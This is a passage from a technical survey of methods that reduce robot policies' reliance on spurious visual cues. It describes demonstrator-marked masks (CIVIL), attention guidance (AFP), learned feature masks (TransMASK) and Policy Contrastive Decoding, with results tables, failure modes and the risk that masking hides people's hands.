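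Editing the task-relevant factors gives a more direct test. If the mug moves 10 cm in the picture, the predicted movement should change as much with the penalty as without it. The team should measure this change separately, because the ratio of nuisance effect to task effect can improve even when both shrink. Probes can give an early warning. Linear probes trained to read viewpoint, lighting and noise from the values that determine the action were right 64.4% of the time for the base VLA and 25.4% for DILL, compared with 21.7% for guessing. This is good evidence that DILL removed much of the easily readable nuisance information, but probes would also score near chance on a network that had discarded everything. The team should therefore also train probes to read the target's position, the gripper's pose and the object's identity, and check that their accuracy does not fall.

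These checks are most useful when the team repeats them for several values of $\lambda$. As the penalty grows, the shortcut degree should fall first, while the response to a moved mug stays the same. Once that response weakens too, the penalty is too strong. The team should choose a value of $\lambda$ below that point, and a separate value for each group of tasks if the groups need different information.

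## Removing the background from what the policy sees

The objectives in the previous section train the network to ignore nuisance factors that remain in its input. A builder can instead decide which parts of the scene matter and remove or weaken the rest, since a policy can't rely on a tablecloth that is missing from its input. The result depends on who or what chooses the parts to keep. Demonstrators can point them out, a pretrained vision model can find them, or the policy can learn to choose them while it learns the task. A builder can also leave training unchanged and correct the policy's predictions while the robot is running.

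### Demonstrators mark what matters

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, consider a cup that stands next to a bowl in every demonstration. Suppose the bowl is always 10 cm to the left of the cup. If $c$ and $b$ are the positions of the cup and the bowl, in centimetres from the left end of the counter, the gripper can find the cup with any rule of the form

$$\text{target}=w\,c+(1-w)(b+10).$$

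Every value of $w$ fits the demonstrations perfectly. But if $w$ is 0.5 and someone moves the bowl by 20 cm, the gripper misses the cup by 10 cm. More demonstrations with the same arrangement can't determine $w$, but deleting the bowl from the images can, because the policy then has only $c$ to use.

In CIVIL, the person demonstrating the task indicates which objects to keep. Before starting, the person sticks printed markers about an inch wide on the relevant objects, and the camera reads their positions and orientations. During the demonstration, the person can also name things that matter, such as the light on a coffee machine. A segmentation program draws boxes around the marked and named objects, and the software blacks out everything outside the boxes. It also paints over the markers so that the robot doesn't learn to depend on them.

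Training then has two stages. In the first, an encoder $f$ and a policy learn from the blackened images $y'$, and some of the encoder's features have to match the marker positions. In the second, $f$ and the policy stay fixed, while another encoder $g$ learns to compute the same features from the complete images $y$ by minimising

$$\sum\lVert f(x,y')-g(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the state of the arm. The robot runs with $g$, so it needs no markers or hints during the task, and no segmentation program slows it down.

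Dai and colleagues tested this in CALVIN, a set of simulated tasks. In one task, the robot had to pick up a red block. The block was on the left or right of the table in training, but could also be in the middle during the test. They trained each method ten times and tested every policy on 100 arrangements. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the middle, while each of the five alternatives succeeded less than 20% of the time.

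One of these alternatives received a cut-out of the marked block, even during the test, so removing irrelevant objects was not enough to make a policy work at new positions. CIVIL also had the advantage of extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labelled with the block's true position but not with any action. These labels may explain much of the gain. The simulator also supplied exact boxes and positions, so segmentation errors could not lower the results.

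Another task shows why the demonstrator needs words as well as markers. The robot had to open a drawer if a light bulb was on and move a sliding door if it was off. A marker can show where the bulb is but not whether it is lit. Once the demonstrator named the bulb, it stayed visible in the blackened images, and CIVIL learned the task from 40 demonstrations. A program that kept only the objects the robot touches would have removed the bulb.

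CIVIL adds little work for the demonstrator. In a coffee-making task, users attached the markers in less than 15 seconds. Given the same teaching time, robots learned the task better with CIVIL than without it.

### A pretrained model chooses

Physical markers cannot help with existing recordings. *AutoFocus-IL* uses a vision-language model to find the key objects, and training then steers the policy's attention towards them. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* introduces a small network, AFP, for the same purpose. To create its training data, people clicked on the relevant parts of one frame, and software extended the selection to the whole recording. Given an image and an instruction, AFP rates the relevance of every pixel from 0 to 1, with high values for the robot and the objects it has to handle.

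The policy still receives the complete image. AFP's ratings serve only as a target for its attention weights during fine-tuning. If $a_i$ is the share of attention that falls on image patch $i$, and $w_i$ is that patch's share of the total relevance, the added loss for one image is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{AFP}}=\sum_i (a_i-w_i)^2.$$

Suppose only two of an image's four patches are relevant, so the target shares are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Attention spread evenly over all four gives a loss of 0.25, and attention split evenly between the two relevant patches gives 0. The target shares depend on area, so a drawer front gets a larger share than its handle even if the handle determines the grasp.

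In 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, this loss's update to improve attention conflicted with the update for learning the right actions. The method removes the conflicting part of the attention update in those steps. Without this correction, training became unstable.

The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with AFP on eight simulated tasks, using 500 demonstrations of each. They then added three to five unrelated objects to the tabletop. On a physical arm, they ran 30 trials per task and condition, and changed the scene by adding spare furniture parts or socks, or by opening a cabinet door. The table gives π0.5's success rates, averaged over the tasks.

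| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With AFP |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, unchanged scenes | 82.8% | 88.4% |
| Simulation, added objects | 41.1% | 71.4% |
| Physical arm, unchanged scenes | 60.0% | 68.7% |
| Physical arm, changed scenes | 26.7% | 53.3% |

Three other models gained 23 to 30 points in the simulated scenes with added objects. On the physical arm, the success rate in changed scenes doubled across 150 trials. That gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller gain in unchanged scenes may be. AFP adds no computing time on the robot because it runs only on the fine-tuning data.

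These tests show that the policies became less sensitive to clutter, but not whether a policy would choose the right task if someone swapped the surroundings of two tasks. The group's attention measurements don't show this either. The overlap between π0.5's attention and human-drawn masks rose from 0.17 to 0.93 in unchanged scenes, but the added loss trains the policy to produce this overlap. With ordinary fine-tuning, the overlap was almost the same in unchanged and cluttered scenes (0.170 and 0.159), although the success rate was half as high in the cluttered ones.

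### A mask learned from the demonstrations

Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, use neither marked objects nor relevance labels. Their method describes each moment by a list of numbers $s$, which includes image features, a box for each object and the pose of the arm. The policy receives

$$z=Ms,$$

where $M$ is a square table of weights that training adjusts along with the policy. The weights in each row are positive and add up to 1, so more weight on one entry of $s$ means less on the others. Once training ends, $M$ is the same for every image.

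Competition for weight can push out a redundant cue. Suppose $s_1$ is the position of the target block, and a second block usually stands near it, so its position is $s_2=s_1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random variation with variance $\sigma^2$. A row that puts weight $m$ on the target block and the rest on the other gives

$$z=m\,s_1+(1-m)\,s_2=s_1+(1-m)\,\varepsilon.$$

The average squared error is $(1-m)^2\sigma^2$, which is smallest when all the weight is on the target. But if the second block always stands in the same place relative to the target, $\sigma^2$ is zero and every value of $m$ gives the same error. In the invented kitchens, where the tablecloth predicted the correct side better than the robot's estimate of the cup's position did, training would favour the tablecloth. The method can therefore remove cues that are less reliable than the relevant feature in the training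 data, but not a shortcut that predicts the action better. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that in a small dataset, the mask may keep irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the action.

They tested TransMASK on a physical arm with three tasks: picking up a block, stacking Lego blocks and scooping from a bowl. They recorded 20 to 25 demonstrations of each on a wooden table, then covered the table with a white sheet, which also removed reflections and changed the shadows. They ran each method for 20 trials per scene and averaged the results over three random seeds.

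On the white sheet, TransMASK did significantly better than ordinary imitation learning and slightly better than CLASS, a contrastive method trained with the sheet in half of its demonstrations. This is a good result for a policy trained only on the wooden table, but the size of the advantage is less clear. The paper charts the success rates for each task, while its text gives the advantage under changed conditions as about 9% in one place and at least 30% in another. The target objects also moved by no more than 5 cm, so the test provides little evidence of whether the policy memorised their positions.

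When the researchers replaced the wooden table with a marble one and varied the lighting in simulation, every method's success dropped by at least 45%, and TransMASK lost almost half of its original performance. They suspect the cause is the image features, which mix objects and background. The mask had reduced the weights on most of these features but left some above zero, and the features change sharply with a new table. TransMASK works best when each entry of $s$ describes either something relevant or something irrelevant, as object boxes do. Getting those boxes from camera images requires running a segmentation model alongside the policy.

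### Comparing predictions with and without the target

A team that can't retrain its policy can still correct the output. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, do this by removing the target instead of the background. A person or an object detector marks the target in the first image, and a tracking program follows it from then on. At each step, software erases the target and fills the gap with plausible background. The policy then makes one prediction from the original image $o$ and another from the edited image $\hat o$, both with the instruction $\ell$. The method combines them as

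$$\pi^*(a\mid o,\ell)=\frac1C\,\pi(a\mid o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid o,\ell)}{\pi(a\mid\hat o,\ell)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Actions that become more likely when the target is visible gain probability, and actions that the policy would choose anyway lose it. Some policies, including π0, output movements without probabilities. For these, the method samples 24 movements from each image and estimates the probabilities from the samples.

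Suppose a policy goes right with probability 0.6 and left, where the target is, with probability 0.4. With the target erased, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If $\alpha=1$, the combined values before scaling are 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 for right and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for left, so the probability of going left rises to 64%. With $\alpha=0.2$, the value that worked best for π0, it rises only to 45%, so the policy is still more likely to go right.

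The correction can strengthen a weak response to the target, but it has no effect if the target doesn't already affect the prediction. If a policy reaches for the Coke can whether or not the spoon is visible, both predictions are the same, the ratio is 1 for every action, and the formula returns the original probabilities.

Wu and colleagues tested it on nine tasks in SIMPLER, with 300 trials per task. The table shows the average success rates when the target is detected automatically, and the time each prediction takes. Octo is a small generalist policy with 93 million parameters.

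| Policy | Success before | Success after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 16.8% | 25.3% | 0.86 s | 1.77 s |
| Octo | 13.8% | 17.9% | 0.21 s | 0.39 s |
| π0 | 63.9% | 69.6% | 0.66 s | 1.09 s |

The best values of $\alpha$ were 0.8 for OpenVLA, 1.0 for Octo and 0.2 for π0. The group compared these values on the same nine tasks, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new ones. Some success rates also fell even though the averages rose. Octo's success rate at closing drawers, for example, fell from 31% to 21%.

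On a physical arm, they fine-tuned π0 on ten demonstrations of each of six tasks and ran 20 trials per task. The correction improved success rates by 108% on average, but the tasks took 24% longer. Because the 108% is a relative improvement, it can make a small change look large. In the block-stacking task, success doubled from 5% to 10%, or from one success to two. The extra time per prediction matters more for a robot that has to react quickly, because it reduces how often π0 can adjust its course from 1.5 to about 0.9 times per second.

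### When the mask is wrong

How much harm a missed target does depends on what the method erases. Policy Contrastive Decoding erases the target from a copy of the image, so a missed target stays in both images and the policy behaves as it did before. Erasing only part of the target reduces the benefit. When OpenVLA had to pick up a Coke can, its success rate was 25% without the correction and 40% with it, but only 32% when the mask missed a fifth of the can and 27% when it missed three-fifths. A program that blacks out everything except the target does more damage when it fails, because it blacks out the target too. Switching back to the complete image may not help a policy that has only seen masked ones, so training should include both kinds.

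Detectors can also select too much or too little of the scene, though this does not always hurt the policy's performance. When asked for a drawer, the detector in these experiments tended to select the whole cabinet. OpenVLA closed the drawer 73% of the time with the detector's selection, compared with 64% when a person selected only the drawer. Octo did worse with the detector's selection (21%, compared with 26 or 27%).

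A mask can itself become a cue. If the masked images for one task always contain one large box and those for another always contain two small ones, a policy could recognise the task from the outlines without using what is inside them. The outlines can also reveal the background if the segmenter leaves ragged edges on a patterned tablecloth and clean edges on a plain one. A team can check whether a policy relies on outlines by filling the visible regions with grey. If the predicted movement hardly changes, the policy is following the outlines.

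Even a perfect mask doesn't change the target's position. If the mug always stood near the sink in training, the policy can memorise that place, as the policies in LIBERO-PRO apparently did, and reach there when the mug is elsewhere. In CIVIL, a competing policy that saw the block cut out from its background still failed in the middle of the table. Masks also can't remove the effects of camera angle and lighting on the target itself.

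An object that is irrelevant to the goal can still block the path. If a vase stands between the gripper and the mug, a mask that keeps only the gripper and the mug makes the direct path look clear. Parekh and colleagues assume that clutter never gets in the way of a grasp. AFP's physical tests counted an open cabinet door as a distraction, although it can also be an obstacle. Success in that task rose from 23% to 53%, but a success rate doesn't show whether the arm touched the door. *DIVA* (2026) weakens irrelevant visual input. Weakening a region instead of deleting it gives the policy some chance to react to an obstacle, but it also leaves distractions such as a tablecloth partly visible.

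### Hiding a person

A person's hand in the robot arm's path is relevant to the task even if the instruction mentions only the mug, because the robot should stop. A mask that hides the hand removes the information the policy needs to stop.

A mask that hides people's hands from the policy may raise the success rate because the robot no longer stops for them. A trial counts as a failure if the robot stops for a hand and runs out of time, and as a success if it pushes past the hand and delivers the mug. Suppose a hand enters the arm's path in 10 of 1,000 tasks. Without a mask, the robot completes 700 tasks and stops for the hand in eight of the ten. With a mask, it completes 850 but never stops for the hand. Success has risen by 15 percentage points, but the arm now fails to stop for a person ten times instead of two, which a test without people would not reveal.

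The danger is the same when the robot receives complete images. CIVIL's second encoder learns to reproduce features computed from images with everything unmarked blacked out. If people stood in the background of the demonstrations, the encoder has learned to leave them out. AFP penalises attention to anything outside the relevant regions, so it would penalise attention to a bystander unless the annotators had marked people as relevant.

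Policy Contrastive Decoding leaves the person in both images but can still make the policy less likely to stop. Suppose a policy that sees a hand near the mug stops with probability 0.7 and moves with probability 0.3. With the mug erased, the policy has less reason to move, and the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. With $\alpha=1$, the formula raises the probability of moving from 0.3 to 0.62.

An unmasked policy is also unsafe if its demonstrations never included stopping for a person. The robot therefore needs a separate protective system, with its own unmasked sensors, that can stop the arm whatever the policy predicts. A team that uses masks should also keep people and obstacles visible to the policy. It should test with a dummy hand in the arm's path and count contacts separately from task success.

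### Choosing a remedy

Builders can mask the background instead of changing the data or the training objective. The best choice depends on what they know about the spurious cue and what they can still change.

| Builder's situation | Remedy to try first | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recording has not begun | Vary nuisance factors within every task | Nobody can vary everything |
| The cue is known and the robot is available | Record the missing combinations, or a shared task that links them | Needs the objects, rooms or cameras |
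| The relevant objects are known, and clutter or backgrounds cause the failures | Use masks during training | Needs labels; may hide obstacles; memorised positions survive |
| The cue affects the whole image, such as camera angle or light | Train on matched views of the same scene | Needs paired images; may remove useful detail |
| Only the place of each recording is known | Balance the data before trying an invariance penalty | Penalties have a poor record with few environments |
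| Retraining is impossible | Use Policy Contrastive Decoding | Nearly doubles computing time; needs some response to the target |

The choice of method also depends on how the robot fails. If it does the wrong task when familiar surroundings are swapped between tasks, adding new combinations of tasks and surroundings to the data or using a method such as DILL is the better choice, because both reduced the shortcut degree in swap tests on physical arms. The tests of AFP, TransMASK and Policy Contrastive Decoding changed the surroundings without swapping them between tasks. If the robot chooses the right object but fails when someone adds clutter, good evidence supports AFP, which adds no computation at run time. If the arm closes its gripper where the mug used to stand, the team needs recordings with the mug in other places, whether or not it also uses a mask.
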